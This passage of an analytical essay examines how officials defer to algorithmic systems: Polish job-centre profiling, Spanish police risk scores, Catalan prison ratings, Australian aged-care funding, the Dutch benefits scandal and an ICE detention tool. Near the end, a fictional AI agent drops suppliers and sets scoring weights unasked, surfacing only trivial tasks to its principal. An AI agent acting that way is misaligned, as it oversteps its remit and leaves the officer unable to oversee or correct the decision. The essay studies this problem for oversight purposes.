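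Chance could explain much of the figure for individual staff. If everybody corrected 0.6 per cent of profiles and each person handled about 110, roughly half the staff would make no corrections. Chance is less likely to explain the figure for whole offices. At the same rate, an office that profiled 100 people would have a 55 per cent chance of making no corrections, but one that profiled 1,000 would have a chance of about one in 400. Unless a third of the job centres were very small, staff at some must have been more inclined to accept the result than staff at others.

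The ministry had reasons to want few corrections. It argued that staff without a mathematical tool would be prone to subjective error when choosing whom to help, and that profiling would make the criteria uniform. Sztandar-Sztanderska and her colleagues also learned unofficially that profiling was a way of coping with too few staff and too little money. An official who rarely corrects the system's output may be doing what the ministry hoped.

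AlgorithmWatch gives less flattering reasons. Staff mostly lacked the time to consider each decision in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, adds that the rules made it hard to change a person's category. Ruiz faces the same pressures when she wants to reject a draft.

There is good reason to doubt that the profiles were right often enough for the 99.4 per cent acceptance rate to be harmless. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, won access to the algorithm in court, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues then examined how the ministry had built it. They found unreliable data about the unemployed and a misapplied psychometric model. The designers had also adjusted the formula to fit their prior assumptions rather than the results of their analysis. Poland's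 Supreme Audit Office separately found the system ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination.

Neither review counted how many profiles were wrong. But if one in ten was wrong, staff who changed 0.6 per cent of all profiles caught at most 6 per cent of the errors. They could have caught half the errors only if the system was wrong in no more than about 1.2 per cent of cases, which would be a surprisingly low error rate for a tool with those faults. Comparing the change rate with the likely error rate gives better evidence of deference than the acceptance rate alone.

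### What staff do when they disagree

An official's error-catch rate is the share of errors she notices multiplied by the share of those she corrects. Most field data combine the two. In 2019, however, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one randomly chosen staff member at each of 190 Polish job centres what they did when they thought a profile was wrong.

| How often staff corrected a profile that seemed wrong | Share of staff |
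|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| Mostly | 40% |
| In half of cases | 9% |
| Mostly not | 24% |
| Never | 9% |

A third of the staff therefore usually or always let a result stand when they thought it was wrong. Automation bias cannot explain this, because these people did not trust the result. They resemble the caseworker who signs a draft despite her doubts because rejecting it could get her into trouble.

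In the survey, 58 per cent of staff also said they mostly or always corrected profiles they thought were wrong. If "mostly" means three-quarters of the time and "mostly not" means a quarter, staff corrected about 59 per cent of these profiles. The true share may be lower, because people tend to exaggerate when asked whether they do their job properly. Even a 59 per cent correction rate would leave most errors in place if staff seldom noticed them. If they spotted one wrong profile in five, for example, they would correct less than 12 per cent of all wrong profiles.

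The survey is hard to reconcile with the ministry's early figures. If staff in 2014 also corrected about 59 per cent of the profiles they thought wrong, a correction rate of 0.6 per cent would mean that they doubted only about one profile in a hundred. Yet in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

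One possible explanation is that staff became bolder. Sztandar-Sztanderska and her colleagues think corrections probably became more frequent after the first months, although the survey indicates that they were still not common practice in 2019. Another is that staff disliked the system in general but seldom formed a view of a particular profile, and so had no basis for overriding it. Giving officials more protection from their supervisors would help only those who doubt a particular profile.

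Some Polish staff used their own judgement. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer made the final decision in many areas, while elsewhere staff treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. They sometimes adjusted the decision to suit what the unemployed person expected. Staff also chose the answers entered into the program, so they could have steered a profile as the child-welfare caseworkers steered their scores.

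### Police risk scores in Spain

Police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén to protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner. The officer who takes the report marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The program weights the indicators, adds them up and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines what police protection the woman receives.

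*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) reports that officers kept the automatic risk level in 95 per cent of cases, a figure taken from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Eticas, which audits algorithms, carried out the audit with a foundation of women who have survived domestic violence, and without access to the ministry's data. At one point the audit gives the figure as 95 per cent of officers, which is a different claim, since a few officers could account for most of the changes.

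Eticas concludes that officers see the score as more than a recommendation and are "delegating their agency onto the system". That may be true, but officers can only raise a level, never lower it, which would keep the override rate low even if they thought hard about every case. Suppose an officer assesses 1,000 women and thinks the system has put 50 of them too low and 50 too high. She can change only the first 50, so her override rate is 5 per cent, although she disagrees with the system in 10 per cent of cases.

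This rule makes sense because it stops an officer from dismissing a woman's fears after the program has rated her at risk. But it also means the Spanish and Polish rates measure different things. Polish staff could change results in any direction, yet they changed far fewer.

Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has been in charge of VioGén since its early stages, told AlgorithmWatch that it uses a "simple algorithm" that gives more weight to the indicators research has linked most closely to repeat violence (*Automating Society Report 2020*, 2020). If those weights are sound, an officer will often be right to keep the program's risk level. But López Ossorio declined to disclose the exact formula. An officer alarmed by, say, a man's threats of suicide may know that the form includes them, but she cannot tell whether the program gave them as much weight as she would.

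The levels reflect resources as well as danger. The designers of an earlier version set the thresholds so that few high-risk cases would be rated low, and so that the number of cases at each level would match the resources available for protection. In 2021, about 87 per cent of the 69,469 active cases were at the two lowest levels. An officer who raises a level therefore commits her colleagues to more work, which may discourage her from doing it. Eticas cites research by Estévez Mendoza (2020) suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic result when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. Eticas had no data on how this affected the women.

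Euronews (2024) reports on a New York Times investigation into the death of a woman whose husband killed her after VioGén had rated her as low risk. The case is a reason to examine the system, but it cannot show whether a more independent officer would have raised the rating. When tens of thousands of women have low ratings, some will be attacked even if the ratings are accurate on average. One would need to know how many of the women in serious danger had received low ratings and how many of those ratings officers had raised. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

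The 95 per cent figure also dates from 2014, and the system has changed since. Spain introduced a new version, VioGén-2, in October 2024. Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory reports in *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) that a revised police protocol took effect in July 2025. Officers may now depart from the score more or less often than they did in 2014.

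### Prison ratings in Catalonia

Officials depart from the output of a third European system at a similar rate, though possibly for different reasons. Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, harm himself or others, or break the terms of a temporary release. The ratings inform decisions about parole, temporary release and transfers between prisons. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that psychologists, social workers and other professionals interview each prisoner at least every six months and enter their findings under preset risk factors. The program rates the risk as low, medium or high, and one of about a hundred "validators" decides whether the rating fits the information.

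Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, estimated that the validators agree with the program "in 95% of cases, if not more". He explained that the result guides the decision but does not dictate it, so a prisoner with a high rating may still be allowed out and one with a low rating may not. Because the 95 per cent concerns the rating, which comes before the parole decision, an official could accept every rating and still decide each parole case for herself.

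Some of the agreement probably arises because the professionals' own judgments influence the program's rating. A psychologist who thinks a prisoner is dangerous will tend to record the factors that make him look dangerous, and the program will then tend to rate him as dangerous. Validators could still be deferring to the program, because they know its rating when they give their own. The prisons could test this by asking some validators to write down a rating before they see the program's.

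Research on RisCanvi gives a hint of what such a test might find. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the program, says it is about as accurate as human experts but tends to be more lenient. If people would rate prisoners more severely without the program, validators should quite often want to raise its rating. A 95 per cent match would then suggest that seeing the rating changes their minds. But the difference in leniency could be too small to move many prisoners from one category to another.

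RisCanvi also raises the question of what counts as an error. The figures in a 2014 official report, the only public data on performance that AlgorithmWatch found, imply that about 11 per cent of the prisoners reoffended. Applied to 1,000 prisoners, they look like this:

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high | 85 | 383 |
| Rated low | 25 | 507 |

The program identified 77 per cent of the prisoners who reoffended. (The article describes this figure as the share of medium- and high-risk prisoners who reoffended, but that cannot be right, because it also reports that 82 per cent of the predictions of reoffending were wrong.) If every prediction that did not come true is an error, the program made 408 errors. Validators disagreed with it in 5 per cent of cases, so they could have corrected at most 50 of those errors.

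But this standard would be unfair to the validators. A medium rating does not mean that a prisoner will reoffend, and nobody could have known which 383 would not. A fairer definition of error would cover ratings that the evidence did not support when the validator saw them, for example because a colleague had recorded another man's conviction as the prisoner's. Daniel Marsh's draft was wrong by this definition, because the letter was already in his file. A reviewer can reasonably be expected to catch such errors, but no published Catalan figure counts them.

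The department defends the program. It told Ara, in *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*, that an external audit in 2023 had found "a robust predictive capacity", comparable to that of similar tools abroad. Government sources put the program's success rate at 75 to 80 per cent, but it is unclear what success means. A tool can identify three-quarters of the people who reoffend even though most of its warnings are false, as the 2014 figures show.

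### When officials defer

These three systems do not represent every office. Field studies in the United States suggest more independence among judges who see risk scores, before trial in Kentucky and at sentencing in Virginia, and among staff who screen reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The Allegheny tool displayed wrong scores for a time, so researchers could study how staff responded to real errors.

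Press reports allege a more serious case of deference, in which people reviewed targets proposed by Lavender, an Israeli military targeting system, very briefly before approving them. The Israeli military denies this account. The dispute makes the reports a poor basis for any estimate, and even an agreed review time would not show how many errors the reviewers missed.

Green judges that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably carry out the oversight that policies expect of them. But officials in Poland apparently differed in how much they deferred to their system, although they all used the same program under the same law. One would expect less variation if the main reason for poor oversight were a fixed limit of human psychology.

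*How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, also criticises earlier research for concentrating on cognitive limits. It identifies four kinds of factor that shape how front-line staff oversee an algorithm: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. This seems a better starting point than asking whether people in general can oversee machines, because an agency can change several of these factors.

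Of the conditions that might lead officials to defer to the system, workload and supervisors' reactions have the most support. Both appear in reports from Poland, and the Spanish research on the pandemic is also evidence for workload. None of this evidence comes from an agency that deliberately varied workload, so busy offices may have differed from quiet ones in other ways. The rules on overrides also matter, at least for the recorded figures, because a Spanish officer is not allowed to lower a score.

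Officials should also be more likely to depart from the output when they have information the program lacks. A Catalan psychologist who has interviewed a prisoner several times can compare the rating with her own impression of him. A Polish clerk who had just met someone, and had to fit that person's answers to a list, had much less to go on. This explanation is plausible but has not been demonstrated, because the Catalan validators agreed with the program's output nearly as often as the Polish staff did.

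Override rates do not distinguish staff who notice errors but are afraid to correct them from staff who do not notice them, and the two groups need different remedies. Those who stay silent might correct many more errors if they did not have to justify a correction, while those who miss errors need more time or better information. Staff who stay silent may also begin to miss errors, if relying on a system makes people worse at spotting its mistakes, as Spatola found.

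The figures from Poland, Spain and Catalonia do not measure how often officials catch the system's errors. Measuring that requires knowing which outputs were wrong, including those that every official accepted. This is easier with old cases, where the outcomes are known. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (2024), Portela, Castillo and colleagues asked professionals and non-experts to predict whether people released from prison would return there, with help from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. An experiment of this kind can distinguish people who follow only good advice from people who follow any advice, but its participants do not have a queue of real cases or a supervisor who may object.

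An agency could use its own files to estimate what share of the system's errors its staff catch, without planting errors to test them. Suppose a job centre has profiled 10,000 people and its staff have corrected 60 of the profiles. It asks experienced colleagues to recheck all 60, and they agree with 45 of the corrections. They also recheck a random 500 of the 9,940 profiles that staff accepted, and find that 40, or 8 per cent, are wrong. That rate implies about 795 uncorrected errors among the 9,940. The staff have therefore caught about 45 of 840 errors, or 5 per cent.

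The colleagues would need to look at the original documents and perhaps speak to the person concerned. If they reread only what the program had used, they would approve Marsh's draft as well.

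## Whether the system or its rule-makers decide: Australian home care and other cases

An override rate means little where officials are not allowed to override. Since 1 November 2025, the Australian government has told the people who assess older citizens for home care to accept the funding level its software produces. As in Ana Ruiz's office, software settles the result and an official issues it. But in Australia the instruction to follow the software is written down, so the case is a good test of whether the system or its rule-makers decide.

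### How an assessment works

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for help for older people, such as cleaning, gardening and personal care. An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The assessor can also use any of the tool's 11 clinically validated tests, such as tests of memory or mobility.

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) explains that one algorithm then sets the person's funding level and another sets her priority, which affects how long she waits. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. According to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, the algorithm first identifies what the person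 can do for herself, then how well her existing help meets her needs, and then any "compounding factors" that make her case more complex than others like it.

Under the Aged Care Act 2024, an official called an assessment delegate approves access to services and decides the funding level, but must decide the level by criteria in the Aged Care Rules. The assessor still helps to plan the person's care, but according to SocialMag (2026), the plan has to stay within the limits the software has set.

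Australian home care has eight funding levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The average step between levels is about A$9,600, but a result one level too low can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, depending on the level.

### Who removed the override

Assessors had wide discretion over funding under the previous programme, Home Care Packages. They lost it through both law and departmental instructions. The new Act and Rules took effect on 1 November 2025. The day before, the department issued a new edition of its assessment manual, which limited overrides to residential care and short-term programmes such as end-of-life care. For ongoing help at home, assessors were not to move anyone from level 3 to level 4, for example.

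The department told assessment organisations that it had "clarified" when overrides were allowed, but its own list of expected questions included one that began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The software still had an override button, which prompted assessors for a reason. But the department said it would monitor how often assessors used it and raise any use outside the guidance with their employers as part of "contract management". The audit office puts those employers' contracts at A$1.5 billion over five years, so the employers had good reason to comply.

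Senators disagree about whether Parliament approved this. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) pointed out that the ban appears in a user guide, and that the rule it cites, rule 81-10, doesn't mention overrides. He sat on the committee that scrutinised the Rules, and he said nobody had suggested to the committee that such guidelines would follow. The department answers that the rule fixes the criteria for each level so tightly that no other result is lawful. Both can be right, because a rule can leave no room for judgement without expressly forbidding it. But a senator could easily have read the rule without realising it would have this effect.

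The reason for the change is also disputed. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill* (2026), opposition senator Anne Ruston said removing the override was "a budget decision" and that the government had consulted no assessors or older people about it. The government says it wanted people with the same needs to get the same care.

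### The argument for consistency

Nita Green, who spoke for the government in that debate, said that under the old programme the result depended on where people lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25 per cent of the packages assessors approved nationally were at level 4, then the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share was up to 60 per cent.

Penny Allman-Payne of the Australian Greens replied that people in some places may need more care, and the figures can't rule that out. The American study of asylum judges was more convincing because cases were randomly assigned to judges, while older people are not randomly distributed across states. The department could have asked several assessors to rate the same recorded interviews. Wide disagreement about the same person would have been much stronger evidence for its case than a comparison between regions.

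The algorithm also ensures consistency only after the interview. If a man tells two assessors that he "manages" in the shower, one may record that he washes without help, while the other may ask more questions and learn that he fell last week. The software will apply the same rules to both entries and may give him two different levels. Some of the old variation between assessors has therefore probably survived, though it is harder to see.

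Green's other argument was that restoring overrides would cost a significant amount and, according to departmental advice, add five months to waiting times. If the budget is fixed, more generous awards leave less for people in the queue. Moving 1,000 people up by one average step would cost about A$9.6 million a year, enough to fund nearly 900 people at the lowest level.

Allman-Payne took the warning as an admission that the tool exists to hold down costs. The warning does suggest that the department expects assessors to raise many more levels than they lower. That could mean that the software underestimates need or that assessors are too generous, and only a comparison with the care people turn out to need could show which. The fixed budget is also open to question. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a digest of an ABC news report, says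 that one MP accused the government of underspending by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. The minister blamed a shortage of capacity among care providers.

### Entries or algorithm

When a result looks wrong, the cause may be what the assessor entered or what the algorithm did with it. In its messages, the department put much of the emphasis on the entries. In a prepared answer about how anyone could know the algorithm would be right, it said that the algorithm was based on data from over 22,000 assessments and that assessors played "a critical role" by using their clinical judgement to fill in the questionnaire.

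Critics reply that an assessor can fill in everything correctly and still get a result she thinks is unsafe. Ruston told the Senate that assessors had raised this concern. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the industry body Ageing Australia said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Such examples come from people who were unhappy with the result, and providers earn more when clients receive more funding. The examples justify investigating the algorithm, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

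A second assessor could test which of the two explanations is right by interviewing the same people without seeing the first set of answers. If the new answers differ and produce a sensible level, the original entries were at fault. If the answers match and a panel of clinicians still finds the level too low, the algorithm is at fault.

The way the algorithm was developed makes the second explanation plausible. According to Hindustan Times, the best method is to assess many people, record the care they need and check whether the care they receive gives good results. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need. Critics worry that the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would, particularly to people with cognitive or complex needs.

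The department often cites its 2023 trial, which collected 22,002 assessments over three months. It commissioned the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data, and the report is among the released papers. Taylor Fry examined whether the data were suitable for building a classification system, but not the system itself. It noted that assessors had hardly used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. It also thought it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect funding. Its remit did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

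The trial tested the questions and gathered data. Ruston said officials had confirmed in June 2026 that the trial did not include the algorithm, and that the department had tested the algorithm only internally. This helps to explain how the government can say it tested the tool while its opponents say it didn't.

Lynda Henderson, who helped to design the tool, told reporters she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. She had influence over the questions but could not stop others from making the answers binding, which complicates the idea that designers hold the power in such offices.

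Assessors may still be able to influence the result through the answers they enter, as the American child-welfare caseworkers did. The Rules set out the first two steps of the calculation, and the department published more about the algorithm on 6 October 2026. Publication lets outsiders check the calculation, but it also helps assessors work out which answer would move a client up a level. If an agency forbids assessors from overriding results openly, they may do so covertly by changing their answers, which makes the agency's data less accurate and leaves no record of their reasons.

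### What the reviews can tell us

Someone who disagrees with her level has 28 days from the decision notice to ask the department to review it. Aged Care Guide gives the results of 541 requests. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

Reviewers therefore changed 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on, or 59 per cent. That share excludes withdrawn requests, and including them could change it. Some people may have withdrawn because they accepted an explanation, and others because they were too ill to continue or had found a quicker way to get a new assessment.

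| Assumption about the 215 withdrawn requests | Changed decisions | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 132 of 224 | 59% |
| Reviewers would have affirmed them all | 132 of 439 | 30% |
| Reviewers would have changed them all | 347 of 439 | 79% |

None of these figures measures the algorithm's error rate, because they cover only people who asked for a review, presumably because their results looked wrong. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If 100,000 people received a decision in the period these reviews cover, the 132 changes would be 0.13 per cent of those decisions. That would be close to the minimum share of wrong decisions, because many people with a poor result never complain. If 10 per cent of the 100,000 decisions were wrong, the reviews would have corrected about one error in 76.

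A reviewer probably has to apply the same criteria as the delegate and, if so, would usually reach a different level by correcting or adding to the answers, not by changing how the algorithm scored them. The 59 per cent would then give some support to the department's view that entries matter, but it would also show that both the assessor and the delegate missed wrong entries. To estimate how many people are on the wrong level, the department would need to reassess a random sample, including people who never asked for a review.

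### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, handles complaints about federal agencies. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported in April that he was investigating complaints about the new assessments but not the algorithm, a limit critics found absurd. His report of 26 October 2026 covered more than that limit suggests, but the limit still matters.

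Anderson found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The law gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they considered clinically inappropriate. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, relaying The Guardian, says he also found that there had been no meaningful consultation on the current model and that the department's public statements gave the impression that earlier trials had covered it. The department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications they were supposed to have. That finding is awkward for the government, which relies on assessors' skill in filling in the questionnaire, and for its critics, who want to give assessors more power.

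Anderson also found that the department had not followed two recommendations from the Robodebt royal commission. One called for published rules and a path to review, and the other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

Anderson said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A departmental official had written a year earlier that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it, although the equations for the compounding factors did not appear in the Rules. The two statements are compatible because people could have understood the algorithm if they had seen all of it. The obscurity came mostly from a decision about what to publish. The department has since released more information, but Anderson thought it unclear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

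His sharpest criticism, reported by Orange City Life, was that the department had failed to grasp "key components of the legal framework it created" and might still not understand them. This suggests that rule-makers do not always know what they are choosing.

According to EconoTimes, Anderson did not examine whether the algorithm's results were clinically sound or work out how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports that the Ombudsman said many outcomes were inappropriate. Complaints can support that remark about the cases they describe, but they cannot show how often outcomes were inappropriate for everyone else. SocialMag describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite substantial needs. Her case also shows why the second algorithm matters, because even the right funding level is of little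 use to someone whose condition may worsen before the money arrives.

The central one of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" it and pointed instead to a narrower route, in which assessors could refer exceptional cases to the department. The government had promised this route in July and announced it in October, and expects it to start in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms' rules and plans to publish the results in the first half of 2027.

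An override leaves the judgement to the assessor, who has visited the person at home and seen how she gets out of a chair. A referral passes it to an official in the department, who has the file and possibly the assessor's explanation. Referral has the advantage of letting the department apply one standard across the country, but it takes time and excludes anyone whose case the assessor doesn't consider exceptional.

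### The Senate inquiry and the fate of the bill

A Senate committee had been examining Support at Home since November 2025. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed long waits, rising prices and flaws in the assessment tool among the problems that were "all too often accelerating decline". The committee was due to finish in November 2026, but instead it published an interim report with 19 recommendations and extended its inquiry by a year.

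According to Head Topics, the committee asked for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides during assessment. Senators argued that the two algorithms often underestimate need. Labor's senators declined to comment on the recommendations until the final report.

The Senate passed the override bill on 2 July 2026, with Labor opposed. The bill still had to pass the House of Representatives when Wallace (2026), in *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments*, welcomed the vote on 10 July. It had evidently not become law by November, since the Ombudsman in October and the Senate committee in November were both asking for legislation to do the same thing. Accounts of the bill can give the impression that it became law. The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, for example, said that "Parliament" had sent the government a message.

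The bill would have let assessors override both the funding level and the priority. It would also have required decision notices to explain the algorithm's part in the result, and given people assessed since November 2025 the right to a new assessment. In August, a separate Senate motion, whose text appears in the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026), called on the government to abolish the tool. Such a motion expresses the Senate's opinion but doesn't oblige the government to act.

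### Who could have changed an Australian result

Several people could affect an older person's funding, but most of them could affect only part of the process.

| Who | What they could change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The answers in the questionnaire | Had to accept the resulting level |
| Delegate | An error in the decision, by requesting a correction within 42 days | Had to apply the criteria in the Rules |
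| Reviewer | One person's level, if she asked in time | Probably bound by the same criteria |
| Department | The manual, the algorithm and the instructions to contractors | The Act and the Rules |
| Minister | The Rules | The Act and scrutiny by Parliament |
| Parliament | The Act | Both houses had to agree |

The first three could help one person at a time, mainly by finding a mistake in the record. If the record was accurate and the level was still wrong, only the last three could do anything about it. The evidence therefore favours the view that the rule-makers decide. A new manual was enough to stop assessors across the country from changing levels, even if the software became no more persuasive and the assessors no less careful.

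This is also delegation inversion, because the delegate holds the legal power to decide and the software determines what she decides. The rule-makers chose how to treat a type of case and made the result binding, but none of them considered the woman with the neurological disease. If the Ombudsman is right that the department did not understand its own legal framework, the department also made these rules binding without fully knowing what it had done. It is no less responsible, because no one else was in a position to find out.

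### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay years of childcare benefit. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. The algorithm and the law did different kinds of damage, although people often describe the scandal as an algorithmic failure.

The Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials checked the highest-scoring applications without being told why they had scored high. One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had used nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways.

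The model influenced whom officials investigated, but the size of the debt came from a strict reading of the law. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit. If she had received €10,000 and lacked proof of a €500 payment, she could owe the full €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule might have cost her about €500.

If the authority had applied the strict rule without the model, it would still have ruined parents, though a different group, perhaps with fewer foreigners among them. If it had used the model with a proportionate rule, it would still have singled out people without Dutch nationality, which is a serious wrong in itself, but most of them would have faced a demand for receipts and a modest bill. Human investigators also did similar damage without a score. In 2014, a fraud team stopped the benefits of more than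 200 families because it suspected their childminding agency.

The official who checked a high-scoring file might have cleared an innocent parent, although it was hard to know what to look for. Once she found a gap in the paperwork, she had little power over the size of the debt. Ministers and Parliament could have softened the law at any time. The judges of the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, could have done so too, but they upheld the strict reading for years before abandoning it in October 2019. Managers at the authority also had a chance to act. One of its own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised them in 2017 that the authority had treated the families in the childminding case unlawfully and should compensate them, but the parents had to wait years longer for redress.

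### The US immigration detention tool

In the United States, managers changed the software itself. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to rate whether an arrested immigrant is likely to abscond or endanger the public. The tool originally also recommended detention or release. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the release recommendation in 2017, after President Trump called for much wider detention. An ICE spokesman confirmed the change and said staff could still override the tool.

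This is strong evidence that managers changed the tool to fit the policy, since the agency admitted what it had changed and no new finding about risk accompanied it. It is weaker evidence that the new software caused more detention, because the same policy also put pressure on staff in other ways.

Figures from a lawsuit brought by the New York Civil Liberties Union suggest that the risk rating did not determine who was released. From 2013 to June 2017, ICE's New York office released about 47 per cent of the people it had rated as low risk. From then until September 2019, it released about 3 per cent. If the rating had determined the outcome, the release rate for this group should have stayed much the same. The rating seems to have had limited influence in the earlier period too, since more than half of the people rated as low risk stayed in custody.

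Officers in New York could have released some of these people, since ICE said that overrides were possible. But a release meant going against both the software and the agency's leaders, and almost nobody was released. In 2020, a federal judge ordered the office to stop applying what he found was probably an unlawful policy of refusing nearly all releases. His order rightly targeted the agency's conduct, because officers could have kept detaining low-risk people even if ICE had restored the release recommendation.

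## What AI agents that draft, act and assign tasks add

The US detention tool, the Polish profiles and the Australian funding levels each supplied one result at one point in a case, and people did the rest of the work. An AI agent can run the whole case, and may turn to an official only when it reaches a step that it cannot do or is not allowed to approve.

### From a single result to a list of tasks

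Kolt distinguishes language models, "copilots" that produce text on request, from AI agents, "autopilots" that carry out a job. The user gives an agent an open-ended goal. The agent breaks it into tasks, collects information with tools such as search engines and spreadsheets, and then acts, for example by typing and clicking in a web browser.

Grace Obi, a fictional procurement officer, has £150,000 to buy 300 laptops for her council's schools by 1 September. She gives this goal to an AI agent, which takes these steps:

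1. It plans the purchase, from the specification to the contract.
2. It searches for suppliers. Eleven local firms sell suitable laptops, but only three have online catalogues that the software can read, so it drops the other eight.
3. It sets the scoring, with 90 per cent of the marks for price and 10 per cent for the warranty.
4. It invites the three firms to bid, answers their questions and scores the bids.
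5. It drafts an award to a firm called Calder, with a page of reasons.
6. It sends Obi whatever it could not finish.

Obi's list has four items. She must declare that she has no conflict of interest, confirm the budget code, phone Calder about a missing insurance certificate, and sign the award by four o'clock, when Calder's price expires. Each request is reasonable, and none mentions the warranty.

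The third firm's bid was too expensive. The other two were scored on price and warranty. The lowest price earned 100 points, a higher price earned proportionally fewer, and each year of warranty added 25 points.

| | Price per laptop | Warranty | Total if the warranty counts for 10% | Total if the warranty counts for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder | £420 | 1 year | 92.5 | 85.0 |
| Penrose | £465 | 4 years | 91.3 | 92.3 |

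Penrose wins if the warranty's weight is above about 11.5 per cent, and schools that keep laptops for four years might well want it to be. But Obi doesn't learn of the weights until the award reaches her, if she learns of them at all. Procurement rules generally forbid a buyer to change the weights after seeing the bids, so she would have to start again and miss the September deadline. She can still refuse, but the consequences of refusing became much worse while the AI agent was working.

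None of this would be delegation inversion if Obi had considered the weights and the eight missing firms before the invitations went out. Her signature would then complete her own decision, and the phone call would be an ordinary task.

A longer chain of steps is also more likely to contain an error. If each of ten steps goes right 98 per cent of the time, and no later step corrects an earlier one, the whole chain goes right only about 82 per cent of the time (0.98 to the tenth power).

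Agencies are not used to supervising work of this kind. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six agencies. The agencies' data protection and security units approved a digital project when it began or changed, and generally did not oversee it continuously after that. Such a unit could approve Obi's AI agent in January and never see the weights it chose in June. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the supervision must move to the departments that use AI agents. But the interviewees said that staff there often had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw overseeing imperfect tools as a burden. Six people, all recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated, cannot represent German government, but other agencies may well have the same problem.

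### Summaries for asylum officers

Most government evaluations cover language models that draft text for officials, which is only one of the things an AI agent does. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Officers with the summaries spent 23 minutes less on average reviewing each transcript than a comparison group. That is 32 per cent less time, which implies about 49 minutes compared with 72. The officers logged their own times, for 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

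Technical specialists read every summary before the officers did and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. This sensibly protected applicants, but it also removed the cases that could have shown whether officers catch errors. A sample check found that decisions in the two groups were of similar quality, which is reassuring about officers who receive screened summaries. Without screening, the same error rate would give officers 90 flawed summaries in every 1,000, and the pilot does not show how many they would notice.

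The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some officers said this reduced the time they saved. Errors would also take longer to find, since an officer who doubted one sentence might have to search 50 pages for its source.

None of the 11 officers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. Their own accounts are weak evidence, because someone who relies too much on a summary will not know what it left out. Only 26 users replied to the survey, and about six of them (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the summaries.

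The second tool in the evaluation searches the Home Office's information about applicants' countries of origin and saved an average of 37 minutes per case. Its designers required officers to open the full document as well, which is a useful safeguard if officers read it. According to the legal opinion that EIN reported, both tools are objectionable because they create new text for the officer to consider and do not merely organise the existing sources.

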